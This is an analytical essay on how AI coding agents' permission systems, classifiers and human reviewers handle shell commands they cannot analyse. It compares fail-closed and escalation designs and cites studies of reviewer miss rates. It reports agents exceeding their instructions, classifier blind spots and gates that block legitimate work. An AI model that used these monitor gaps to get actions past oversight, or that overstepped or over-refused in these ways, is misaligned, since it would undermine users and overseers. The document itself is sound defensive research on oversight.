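For (c), Manual mode asks before running the script. If the user chooses not to be asked again, Claude Code saves a rule for that repository. The rule matches the text `./clean.sh`, so it still applies after someone edits the script. Rules that deny access to particular files do not apply when a script opens those files itself. Anthropic recommends the sandbox to block that access.

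Many users will not see these prompts, because recent versions start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode, where the classifier reviews most of these commands instead.

### Zed, Gemini CLI and GitHub's parser

The code editor Zed matches an agent's terminal commands against regular expressions. Zed's *Tool Permissions* explains that it splits chained commands and checks each part. If no pattern matches, Zed asks for confirmation, unless the user has changed that default to `allow` or `deny`. The documentation does not describe a separate outcome for chains that Zed cannot split. Users cannot override some built-in rules, including one that blocks `rm -rf $HOME`. That rule matches the name `HOME`, a variable that normally holds the path of the user's home directory. It does not look up variables' values, so it cannot determine whether `OUT` in (b) holds the same path.

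Google's terminal agent, Gemini CLI, passes commands to `bash -c` on most systems, as Google's *Shell tool (`run_shell_command`)* describes. Its rules match commands by prefix or regular expression, and by default it asks before running any shell command. According to Google's *Policy engine*, a command that uses redirection requires confirmation even if a rule allows the command, unless the rule also permits redirection. When no user is present, Gemini CLI denies any action that would require confirmation. If several rules match, the one with the highest priority applies, even if another is stricter, so a user's `allow` can override a built-in `deny`.

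GitHub's draft *Bash Command Parser Specification* describes the parser that helps decide shell permissions in its Copilot SDK, a toolkit for building agents. The specification limits the parser to finding command names and requires it to return an answer for every input, including malformed text. Rice's theorem does not rule this out, because finding command names depends on the program's text, not on what the program does.

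The parser returns `rm` for (a) and (b) and `./clean.sh` for (c). If the parser finds no name, the permission system must deny the command unless a rule contains the command's exact text. The specification warns developers against running a command because the parser found no name in it, and against treating a name as proof that the command is safe. It does not require the system to tell the user that parsing failed.

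| System | What it documents as uninterpreted | Default | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Scripts with variables, wildcards, redirection, substitution or control flow | Sandbox and approval settings decide | No notice described; a separate command shows matching rules |
| Claude Code, Manual mode | Commands it cannot fully parse or that exceed 10,000 characters | Ask | Approval needed; a specific flag for some deletions |
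| Zed | No category defined | Ask if no pattern matches | Approval needed |
| Gemini CLI | No general category; redirection needs extra permission | Ask, or deny if no user is present | Approval needed |
| GitHub's parser | Text in which it finds no command name | Deny unless a rule has the exact text | No explanation required |

### One rule, three commands

The defaults matter less once users write rules to reduce the number of prompts. Suppose a user allows `rm -r` in each system, or `rm` in GitHub's, to let the agent clear build files. The documented matching rules then lead to these results:

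| System | (a) `rm -r build/` | (b) `rm -r "$OUT"` | (c) `./clean.sh` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Allowed | Rule does not apply | Rule does not apply |
| Claude Code, Manual mode | Allowed | Allowed, unless the deletion check intervenes | Asks |
| Zed | Allowed | Allowed | Asks |
| Gemini CLI | Allowed | Allowed | Asks |
| GitHub's parser | Allowed | Allowed | Rule does not apply |

Only Codex withholds the permission from (b) just because it contains a variable. The other systems match the visible text, so they treat `"$OUT"` the same way as `build/`. The user probably had a directory like `build/` in mind, but the rule also covers whatever `OUT` holds when the command runs.

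Codex's caution excludes many harmless scripts from its subset, because variables and wildcards are common in ordinary shell commands. The user's rules cannot approve the individual commands in those scripts. Looking up `OUT` just before (b) runs would reduce this problem, but none of these documents describes that step.

In all five systems, a rule allowing (c) would approve only a name, so it would still apply after someone changed the script.

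### Permission systems beyond the shell

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They looked for systems that require little effort from users, define policies formally, and enforce them deterministically, without relying on a language model's judgment. Twelve proposals had deterministic enforcement and eleven had formal policies, but none fully achieved all three aims.

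The commercial agents tended either to prompt users frequently or to review actions automatically in ways users could barely see or control. Codex offered automatic review as an explicit setting, which was off by default. The Claude chatbot's "Needs approval" setting was less clear. With it selected, Claude created an email draft without asking, and only the browser's developer console showed that the system had marked the request as needing no approval. A user who didn't check the console would not learn that a review had taken place or whether it was conclusive.

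Michael and Roesner also found that no proposal included formally verified enforcement code. They argue that this code is a good target for verification because it is a small part of an agent, yet the safety of the rest depends on it. A command parser is a natural candidate. GitHub's specification instead relies on a minimum of 15 tests, which cannot cover every command an agent might write. Verification could prove that a parser always splits commands correctly and applies the right rules to them, though it would not show what a script such as `./clean.sh` does.

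## Refusing what cannot be analyzed

A gate *fails closed* if it blocks every action whose check the monitor cannot complete, and *fails open* if it lets such actions run. The case for failing closed is that wrongly running an action can do more harm than wrongly blocking it. If a gate wrongly runs (b), `rm -r "$OUT"`, the user may permanently lose a home directory. If it wrongly blocks (b), the agent loses a step and can propose `rm -r build/` instead, which the monitor can analyze. The gate should therefore run an action only after a check has shown it to be safe.

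This argument assumes that refusing an action does little harm and that agents can restate their actions in a form a monitor can check. Operating systems and web browsers have long refused programs they could not check, and their history provides some evidence about both assumptions.

### Fail-safe defaults

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists "fail-safe defaults" among eight principles for designing secure systems, and credits E. Glaser with suggesting it in 1965. A system that follows this principle refuses access unless it finds a reason to permit it.

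They give two main reasons for denying access by default. In a large system, the designers won't consider some objects carefully enough, and the default then determines who can reach them. The default also affects whether anyone notices mistakes. A mistake in a list of permissions tends to lock out a legitimate user, who soon complains, whereas a mistake in a list of exclusions tends to let in someone who should be kept out, which may go unnoticed in normal use. The array fault in Coverity's early tool went unnoticed for months in the same way.

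Saltzer and Schroeder were writing about permissions. Checking whether a user may read a file always produces an answer, but analyzing a script may not. Failing closed extends their principle by treating a missing proof like a missing permission. This can be burdensome, because an owner can grant a permission in seconds, while a proof may take a lot of work or may not exist.

### The eBPF verifier

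The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, fails closed on eBPF programs. Users load these small programs into the kernel, for example to filter network traffic. A fault in one could crash the whole machine, so a part of the kernel called the *verifier* first tries to prove that the program uses memory safely and always finishes. If the verifier can't prove both, the kernel refuses to load the program.

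The verifier uses abstract interpretation. The Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* explains that it simulates each instruction along the possible paths and records the range of values each register, a small storage slot in the processor, can hold. If the program tests whether a value is greater than 8, the verifier records a minimum of 9 on the branch where it is and a maximum of 8 on the other. It skips the rest of a path if it has already accepted a more general state at the same point in the program.

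The verifier also rejects programs that take too long to analyze. *BPF Design Q&A*, another page of the documentation, gives a limit of one million explored instructions. The limit was 128,000 before Linux 5.2, according to eBPF Docs. The verifier also limits branches and stored states, and according to the documentation, the only way to find out whether it will accept a program is to try to load it.

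Some of the rejected programs are safe. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that stores two records one after the other in an 800-byte buffer. The first takes up *u* bytes, where *u* is between 0 and 800. The second starts at position *u*, and the program limits it to 800 − *u* bytes, so it ends at position 800 at the latest. But the verifier keeps a separate range for each value. It calculates that the second record starts between 0 and 800 and is up to 800 bytes long, so it rejects the program because the record might end at 1,600, outside the buffer.

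Developers then have to change the program until the verifier accepts it. Jia, Qin and colleagues examined 72 such changes in popular eBPF projects in *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025), and found that the original program was safe in every case. The most common change was to split up or simplify a program that exceeded the verifier's limits. BMC, a cache that speeds up the data store Memcached, needed only two programs in principle, but its developers had to divide it into seven. In other cases, developers rewrote correct source code so that the compiler would produce instructions the verifier could follow.

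Most rejections in another collection were justified. In *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026) reproduced 235 rejections from developers' questions, bug reports, fixes and the kernel's own tests. The program had a bug in 191 cases. In the other 44, the source code was correct, and the remedy was to change the compiler's output, the environment or the verifier. Neither study measures how often the verifier rejects safe programs in general, because both began with recorded rejections.

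The verifier has no separate verdict for "unknown". Zheng and colleagues describe two programs that the verifier rejected with the same error message. One had a bug, and the other was correct, but the compiler had translated it into a form the verifier could not analyze.

### Restricting the language

A system that fails closed will refuse less often if people write programs in a form that is easy to check. Google's Native Client, which ran untrusted machine code in a web browser, required them to do so. On common processors, instructions vary in length, so the same bytes can form different instructions depending on where the processor starts reading. A program can also calculate where to jump as it runs, so a checker cannot always tell which instructions will run. Native Client rejected a program unless its calculated jumps could land only at addresses divisible by 32 and no instruction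 crossed such an address. A checker could then find, in a single pass, every instruction that might run, and reject the program if any was forbidden. Ordinary compilers did not follow these rules, so Google supplied a modified one.

WebAssembly, which later replaced Native Client, has similar restrictions built into the language. A jump can go only to the start or end of a block that encloses it, and each instruction has fixed input and output types. A browser can check these rules in one pass over the program. The browser enforces memory bounds while the program runs, stopping it if it tries to access memory outside its own, so the check does not try to prove that every access stays within bounds. It also does not try to prove that the program finishes.

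Jia and colleagues propose a comparable division of labor for the kernel. In their system, Rex, developers write kernel programs in a restricted form of Rust, whose compiler checks memory safety. Other checks happen while the program runs, including a timer that stops it if it takes too long. This removes the need for the verifier, but users have to trust the Rust compiler. Like eBPF, Rex aims to prevent accidents rather than attacks.

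For an agent, the equivalent is a tool that accepts only narrow requests, such as deleting one named directory inside the project. Codex's analyzable subset of the shell is less strict, since it still allows (c), `./clean.sh`, whose effects the monitor cannot determine.

### Making the producer supply the proof

*Proof-carrying code*, which George Necula and Peter Lee introduced in the 1990s, requires the producer of a program, rather than its recipient, to prove that the program is safe. The recipient checks the proof, so it does not have to trust the producer. Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one only requires confirming that each step follows from earlier steps.

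Sun and Su (2025), in *Prove It to the Kernel*, applied this idea to programs that the eBPF verifier rejects. Sun (2025), in *bpf: Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*, a proposal to the Linux developers, describes how their system, BCF, works when a check fails:

1. The kernel traces back through the instructions that led to the failed check and records exact formulas for the values involved, instead of ranges.
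2. It writes a condition that can be true only if the program reaches this point and breaks the rule.
3. It pauses and sends the condition to a logic solver outside the kernel.
4. If the condition can never be true, the solver returns a proof of this.
5. The kernel checks the proof and resumes the analysis with the new fact.

In the example with two records, the condition is that *u* is between 0 and 800 and *u* + (800 − *u*) is greater than 800. The proof that this is impossible has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. The largest proofs in Sun's tests were about 8 megabytes, and the kernel checked them in around three seconds.

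With these proofs, the kernel accepted 403 of 512 programs that it had previously rejected, or 79%. The other 109 may also be safe, since BCF may have failed to prove it. The 512 came from a collection of 1,588 files, after Sun removed those that took the verifier through the same analysis as another file. In reply to the proposal, Alexei Starovoitov, an eBPF maintainer, said that many of the failures in the larger collection were similar and asked which gaps in the verifier had caused them. If a few gaps account for most of the 403 programs, ordinary improvements to the verifier might let the kernel accept many of them without proofs.

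A mistake in the proof checker can undo the benefit of refusing by default. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in BCF's checker. For some kinds of proof step, the checker accepted the stated conclusion without verifying it. They showed that an attacker could forge a proof and get an unsafe program into the kernel. Their replacement, Keel, comes with a machine-checked proof that it accepts a certificate only if the condition is impossible. In the kernel, Keel was also 1.3 times as fast as BCF's checker. Keel still relies on the verifier to write the right condition, and *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) warns that the verifier is hard to keep correct because it is large and changes often.

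An agent could also supply a proof with each action, much as the skills in Metere's design do. But the kernel has a precise rule for which memory accesses are safe and a precise model of what each instruction does. Shell commands have at best partial models, and a policy such as "delete only build files" may have no formal definition.

### Measuring the cost of refusal

In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) argues for refusing an agent's action when a check is inconclusive, and measures the drawbacks of doing so. An attempted action can succeed, fail cleanly, or fail silently. A *clean failure* has no effect, and the agent learns about it. A *silent failure* takes effect in the wrong way without an error signal. *Applicability* is the share of actions that are allowed and have the right effect. *Safety* is one minus the share of silent failures among allowed actions.

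The main experiment used 640 edits to 224 Python files. Althoubi prepared the correct result of each edit in advance, then shifted or reindented the surrounding code, as might happen between the time an agent reads a file and the time it changes it. The outcome depended heavily on how the edit identified its target:

| How the edit identifies its target | Correct | Silent failure | Clean failure |
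|---|---|---|---|
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% | 0.9% |
| Quoted code, approximate match | 97.7% | 2.3% | 0% |
| Quoted code, ignoring whitespace | 57.1% | 0% | 42.9% |
| Quoted code, exact match | 17.6% | 0% | 82.4% |
| Robust-Apply | about 51% | almost 0% | about 49% |

Althoubi's own method, Robust-Apply, applies an edit if the quoted code matches exactly one place in the file. If it doesn't, the method accepts an approximate match only if the similarity is at least 0.90 and exceeds that of the next best match by at least 0.20. Otherwise it refuses the edit. Robust-Apply made one silent error in 8,320 trials. These included edits in several places at once, on which approximate matching failed silently 39% of the time.

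Out of every 100 single edits, Robust-Apply refuses about 47 that approximate matching would have applied correctly, and it prevents about 2.3 silent errors. It therefore refuses roughly 20 good edits for each silent error it prevents, which is worthwhile only if a silent error does more than 20 times as much damage as a refusal. Silently corrupted source code may well do that much damage, unless tests would catch the error anyway.

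Althoubi considers unnecessary refusals recoverable because the agent finds out about them and can try again, so each one results in "a wasted step rather than a corrupted state". The experiments do not test this claim, because no agent had to respond to a refusal. Althoubi says the next step is to study agents on real tasks.

A second experiment, on shell commands, offers less support for failing closed. The checker tests whether a command has valid syntax, whether its program exists and whether the program's help text lists its options. Among 9,930 commands, it caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and flagged 10.0% of the valid ones, or 7.0% when it abstained on one ambiguous kind of option. But abstaining here means allowing the command, so the checker fails open in those cases. It also tests only whether a command is valid, and (b) and (c) are both valid.

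### How agents respond to refusals

Anthropic reports that when the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, Claude usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user. Other studies suggest that whether an agent recovers from a blocked action depends on the monitor as well as the agent.

*TACT-Bench* (2026) compares two gates for agents that use tools. Tool-Guard blocked 7.1% of the calls it checked, and the agent still reached the outcome that the benchmark defines as safe in 91.7% of the episodes with a block. PG-Checklist blocked 32.2% of calls, and the agent reached that outcome in only 64.6% of the episodes with a block. These two success rates are not directly comparable, because Tool-Guard's blocks fell almost entirely on episodes with an attack. PG-Checklist also blocked an authorized call and never approved it later in 101 benign episodes, 100 of which failed. An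 agent can recover from a block by restating the action only if the gate eventually accepts some version of it.

One refusal can also cause many later failures. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a gate that denies a call when it cannot fully model the call's effect, as with general shell commands or market orders without a price. In its medical tests, the gate denied patient registration in every benign case, and most of the later calls then failed because the patient did not exist. Agents, or the software they run, may also keep making requests that a gate will never grant. In *Permission Denied* (2026), coding agents under a strict security policy hit at least 5,250 network denials in 500 trials, more than ten per trial on average.

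A good explanation makes recovery more likely. Zheng and colleagues gave language models 75 eBPF programs to repair. Qwen3.6 27B repaired 22 at the first attempt when given the verifier's own log, and 38 when given a diagnosis of where the proof had failed. One retry raised these figures to 30 and 44. Larger models would probably do better, but a stronger verifier would not solve the whole problem, because 31 of the model's 53 failed repairs with the raw log passed the verifier and then failed tests of what the program was supposed to do. An agent that restates an action to satisfy a monitor may likewise produce one that is safe but does not do the task.

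### Actions that have no checkable form

Restating works well for (b), where the agent can look up `OUT` and write the path in full. It may work for (c) if `clean.sh` contains a few simple deletions that the agent can propose directly. It does not work for a compiled installer whose source code is unavailable, or for many routine development tasks. To run a project's tests, for example, an agent has to run whatever code the tests contain, and no list of literal commands can replace that. A gate that refused every action with unknown effects would stop a coding agent from testing its own work.

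Althoubi argues that developers should change the interface when an action gives the monitor nothing to check. For example, they could replace a general shell with narrower tools, or review an installer once and have the monitor confirm that the file has not changed. Saltzer and Schroeder advise skepticism about reusing the result of an earlier check, because the system must update that result whenever the facts change. The installer would need a new review after every update, and its effects might still depend on the machine. These measures make failing closed practical for a fixed set of tasks, such as issuing refunds, but they are much harder to apply to an agent that users expect to handle any programming task.

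### Users who turn the monitor off

Users may turn off a gate that refuses too much. Claude Code originally asked for approval of every file change and shell command by default, which Anthropic calls "purposefully conservative". Some developers responded by using `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, which disables all the prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this setting as unsafe in most situations. These developers were avoiding requests for approval, which are less of an obstacle than refusals.

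Failing closed can lose its benefit if even a few users respond by turning the gate off. Blocking unknowns raised the share of violations that the Cumulative Consent Ledger would stop by only five percentage points, to 94.2%. If blocking them also led more than about 5% of otherwise similar users to turn the gate off, the gates would stop fewer violations overall.

Saltzer and Schroeder anticipated this problem with another of their eight principles, "psychological acceptability", which requires protection to be easy enough to use that people apply it routinely and correctly. One response is to make the check mandatory, as the kernel does with its eBPF verifier. But an administrator can still load a kernel module, an older kind of extension that the verifier doesn't check. The verifier's developers have also made refusals rarer by raising its limits and extending it to analyze more kinds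 of program.

Failing closed does not have to make an agent slow. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) tested several agent systems by deliberately introducing faults. The configurations that failed closed blocked all the unauthorized effects in the test, and one of them was no slower than the system that failed open. The full version, which also kept records so that it could recover from faults, ran at about one-seventh of that speed. It required evidence before marking an action as complete, so it left actions unresolved when it could not write the evidence.

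### When refusing does harm

Blocking an action is safe only if the situation stays safe without it. Suppose a runaway process is filling a server's disk, and an agent proposes `kill "$PID"` to stop it. The monitor does not have the value of `PID`, so it cannot tell which process the command would end. If the monitor blocks the command, the disk may fill up and a database on the same machine may stop recording orders. Blocking can also leave a job half done. An agent might shut down a website to change its settings, and the monitor might then block a restart script whose contents it does not have.

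Saltzer and Schroeder count "unauthorized denial of use" as one of three kinds of security violation, alongside the unauthorized release and modification of information. They had intruders in mind, but a monitor that blocks actions the owner wants can have the same effect.

This harm adds to *k*, the loss from handling an unknown. A gate should pass an action when the probability that it is harmless is above (*L* − *k*)/(*L* + *g*), so a larger *k* lowers the threshold. Suppose a harmful action loses *L* = 100 and a harmless one gains *g* = 1. The threshold is 99% if refusing loses nothing, 49.5% if it loses 50, and zero if it loses 100, as much as the harmful action would. At zero, the gate should always let the action run.

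The eBPF verifier mostly avoids this problem because it refuses programs before they run, and the kernel keeps running without them. The kernel's developers also promise that later versions will accept every program earlier versions accepted, so that an upgrade does not disable a working system. A gate for agents could similarly check a whole plan before its first step, and block the agent from shutting down the website unless the restart script also passes. This is not always possible, because later steps often depend on the results of earlier ones.

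In an emergency, the agent may still be able to propose something the monitor can check. It could look up `PID` and write the number in the command so that the monitor can identify the process. It could also suspend the process with `kill -STOP` instead of ending it, so that someone could resume it if the choice was wrong. Sometimes there is no checkable alternative, or no time to find one. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle does not require refusal even then, because they say their principles "do not represent absolute rules" and work best as warnings. A design that departs from one needs careful review to establish that the resulting risk is controlled or unimportant.

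## Escalating what cannot be analyzed

When a monitor cannot judge an action, a gate can escalate it to the user, a colleague or another program, often a second language model, instead of refusing or running it. Escalation helps only if the reviewer has information or judgment that the monitor lacks, and uses it.

### The reject option

Researchers in pattern recognition have long studied a similar choice. A classifier with a *reject option* may decline to classify an input so that someone else can handle it. "Reject" here means declining to answer, not blocking an action. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rule for when to decline. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* gives a form of this rule in which a classifier should decline when the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from declining.

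To apply the rule to a gate, suppose that running a harmful action costs 100, blocking a harmless one costs 10, and a review costs 1. These numbers are invented. Let *q* be the probability that the action is harmful, and assume for now that the reviewer is always right. The expected costs are:

- run the action: 100*q*
- block it: 10(1 − *q*)
- refer it to the reviewer: 1

Running the action has the lowest expected loss when *q* is below 1%, and blocking it has the lowest when *q* is above 90%. Between these limits, the gate should refer the action to a reviewer. Without a reviewer, the gate would switch from running to blocking at *q* = 1/11, or about 9.1%, where either decision has an expected loss of about 9.1. Review reduces the expected loss most at this point, by about 8.1.

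The gate only needs to establish which of the three ranges *q* is in. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that under Chow's rule, the exact probability does not affect the decision once it is clearly past a threshold. Evidence that *q* is below 1% justifies running the action whether *q* is 0.9% or 0.001%.

An unknown verdict includes no estimate of *q*, so the gate needs one from another source, such as the record of similar commands. That estimate may be poor, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best tradeoff when the probabilities contain errors. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish two reasons for a classifier to decline: the available features may not determine the answer, perhaps because an important one is missing, or the input may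 be unlike anything in the training data.

In action (b), `rm -r "$OUT"`, the missing feature is the value of `OUT` in this session, which a monitor could not learn from any amount of training data.

### When the reviewer makes mistakes

Real reviewers are sometimes wrong, so *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) counts the expert's errors as part of the loss from deferring. It also allows the expert to have information that the classifier lacks, which is often the reason to defer.

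Suppose that a reviewer catches a share *r* of harmful actions and approves every harmless one. The expected cost of referral rises from 1 to

1 + 100(1 − *r*)*q*.

This is less than the cost of running the action if *q* > 1/(100*r*), and less than the cost of blocking it if *q* < 9/(110 − 100*r*). Referral is best only when both conditions hold:

| Harmful actions the reviewer catches | Harm probabilities at which referral is best |
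|---|---|
| 100% | 1% to 90% |
| 89% | 1.1% to 43% |
| 50% | 2% to 15% |
| 13.6% | 7.4% to 9.3% |
| 11% or less | none |

The rows for 89% and 13.6% use rates from a study of Claude Code. A reviewer who catches 13.6% is worth consulting only when running and blocking are almost equally good choices, and even then the review saves at most about 0.24.

The gate also has to decide how much weight to give the reviewer's answer. Suppose an action has a 50% chance of being harmful and the reviewer who catches 13.6% approves it. The probability of harm falls only to about 46%, so the gate should still block the action. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem in numerical forecasting. Its system learns to correct an expert's answer before using it, as one might correct a weather model that always predicts temperatures that are too high. The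 system can learn this correction because it receives the true outcome every time, but a gate often doesn't, because a blocked action never runs.

### How well people review agents' commands

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This rate alone does not show that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve the same share if 97% of the commands were harmless.

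Anthropic therefore ran a controlled test, reported in August 2026, with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behavior. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

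The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed, so letting either one block a command would have stopped 943 in total.

People also caught fewer of the dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Under the invented costs, referring an action to a reviewer who catches 5% is never the best choice.

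Anthropic had an interest in the result, which it published when it announced that auto mode would become the default. The testers may have been less careful than ordinary users, because the code was not their own and they had nothing to lose if a command destroyed it. Knowing that someone was evaluating them may also have made them more careful. Anthropic gives no figures from this study for harmless commands that the testers or the classifier blocked, so the comparison covers only one kind of error.

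The test also differs from reviewing an unanalyzable action because the danger was clear from the text. It measures whether people read a prompt and act on it. A tester who read (c), `./clean.sh`, carefully would still not know what the script does.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session for severity and for whether the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This comparison is weaker evidence because users who choose different modes may give their agents different tasks.

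The decline over a session fits earlier research. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites findings that repeated warnings receive less attention over time, and that people monitor automation less closely when busy with something else. Users often turn to other work after handing a task to an agent.

People may also approve requests just to keep working. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, attributes some repeated approvals to fatigue and pressure to deliver. It warns against treating past approvals as evidence that the user wants similar actions approved automatically. Users can also turn these habits into lasting rules that approve future actions. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Many of these rules covered an interpreter such as Python, which can run any code.

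### Showing the reviewer more

Even attentive users can make mistakes when the prompt shows them too little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. Of these, 80 involved automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a prompt that shows only `python3 setup.py` or `./clean.sh` may look routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains.

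Hossain and colleagues tested whether better evidence helps. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media to review requests from agents that handled email, documents and purchasing. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces and made 12 decisions (960 in all), half of them about requests that violated the user's instructions.

The first interface showed only a short description of the action. The second added the exact arguments. The third added the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth, the Cumulative Consent Ledger's approval screen, contained the same facts as the third but connected the relevant ones in a statement of what the action would do.

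| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| With exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| With instructions and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, organized | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding evidence. Organizing that evidence was associated with a further drop in unsafe approvals, from 39 of 120 to 29 of 120. After adjustment for other factors, the reduction was 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so organization may have made no difference. Organization did not help with violations that depended on a link across several steps, where participants approved 7 of 30 requests with either interface.

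Even with the plainest prompt, these volunteers rejected 45% of unsafe requests, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's study. They had good reason to be suspicious, because reviewing was their whole task and half of the requests were violations. A developer who sees one dangerous command among hundreds of routine ones has no such reason. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main risk when violations are rare, and recommend that future studies vary the proportion of violations.

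Evidence takes time to read, so providing it is not always worthwhile. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) proves that giving an expert an extra source of information is worthwhile exactly when it reduces the expected loss by more than its fee. Suppose the organized evidence doubles the loss assigned to review time from 1 to 2, roughly in line with the times in the table. With the study's error rates and the invented losses for mistakes, replacing the short description with this evidence would reduce the expected loss from mistakes by about 2.6 if the action had a 10% chance of being harmful, and by about 0.7 if it had a 4% chance. The extra evidence would be worth the added review time only in the first case.

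### When the request arrives

Facebook found that the timing of a report can matter as much as its content. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* describes two ways the company used Infer, its bug finder. At first, Infer ran every night on the whole Android codebase, and its developers assigned 20 to 30 of the issues it found to the engineers who seemed best placed to fix them. The engineers fixed almost none, although Infer's developers believed that fewer than 20% of the reports were false.

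The team then had Infer comment on each code change during code review. The share of reports that engineers fixed rose to more than 70%, although the analysis and its rate of false alarms stayed the same. Facebook's engineers gave two explanations. A report from the nightly list made an engineer stop one task and recall the details of another, whereas during code review the engineer was already thinking about the code. A comment on a new change was also more likely to reach the person responsible for it.

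This was a change in practice, not a randomized experiment, and the reports differed somewhat because Infer normally reports only problems that a code change introduces when it runs during code review. The share fixed also measures how often people act on reports, not how often they judge them correctly. Still, the size of the difference suggests that a low response rate may be due to when a tool reports problems and who receives the reports.

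A permission prompt usually reaches the right person, since the user gave the agent its task. But it arrives when the agent reaches a particular command, and the user may be doing something else by then. Users may pay more attention if they are asked for approval at the planning stage. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents but only 3% of its individual permission requests. This difference suggests that users consider plans more closely, but it does not show that they would notice a dangerous step, because people can reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety. A plan also may not specify the commands that the monitor later cannot analyze.

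### Auto mode's two stages

A model can review every action without losing concentration, although it makes other mistakes. In Claude Code's auto mode, as Anthropic first described it in March 2026, a classifier reviewed actions with more potential for harm, such as shell commands and web requests. File reads and searches ran without it, as did edits inside the project directory, which users can undo with version control.

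The review had two stages. In the first, a model gave a one-word verdict and had instructions to block when in doubt. If it flagged the action, the second stage gave a model the same information and asked it to reason before deciding. Anthropic tested the stages on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders:

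| | False alarms, real calls | Misses, real cases | Misses, synthetic attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage could release actions that the first had flagged but could not stop actions that the first had allowed, so it could reduce false alarms but not misses. It removed about 810 false alarms per 10,000 harmless calls and added about one miss for every ten harmful actions.

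Whether the second stage is worth adding depends on how common and how damaging harmful actions are. If a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the second stage is worthwhile unless there are more than about 780 harmful actions for every 10,000 harmless ones. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad, the first stage alone is better even if there is only one harmful action for every 10,000 harmless ones. These estimates are rough because the miss rates come from only 52 cases.

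In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not clearly authorized a force-push, which can overwrite shared history. The user could easily say whether they meant to allow one.

The classifier received the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' outputs. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not use them to get an action approved, and removed the outputs because they might contain an attacker's instructions. In (c), if the agent wrote `clean.sh` during the session, the classifier could evaluate the script because its text was in a tool call. If the script was already in the project, the classifier did not receive its text, even if the agent had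 read the file. In (b), the classifier could determine the value of `OUT` if an earlier command set it to a fixed name, but not if the value appeared only in a tool's output.

Anthropic later gave the classifier more information. For example, the classifier now receives a Git repository's current status before a command that could discard unsaved changes there. Anthropic made some of these changes after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. On attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the revised classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

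After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops relying on the classifier and asks the user. If no user is present, it ends the session. Users see far fewer prompts under this rule, which may help them concentrate. But the requests they do see come from an agent whose proposed actions the classifier has repeatedly blocked as dangerous, and people judge such requests less consistently than the classifier does. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

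### Sending only the uncertain cases to a model

A gate can also start with analysis that takes less compute and use a model only when the result is inconclusive. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for shell commands. It first puts a command into a standard form, for example by decoding disguised text, and then scores its structure, the type of program it runs, the files it affects and its resemblance to known attacks. A low total score means "allow", a high one means "deny", and one in between means "warn". After a "warn", CARE denies the command if any part of the evidence is strong enough. Otherwise it sends the command and the evidence, but not the user's request, to a language model, which denies the command if uncertain.

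In the main test, CARE sent 23 of 549 commands to the model. The comparison version had no model and blocked every command that scored "warn".

| Version | Dangerous commands blocked (of 220) | Harmless commands blocked (of 329) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 75.91% | 1.82% | 0.34 ms |
| With the model | 75.91% | 0.91% | 2.32 ms |
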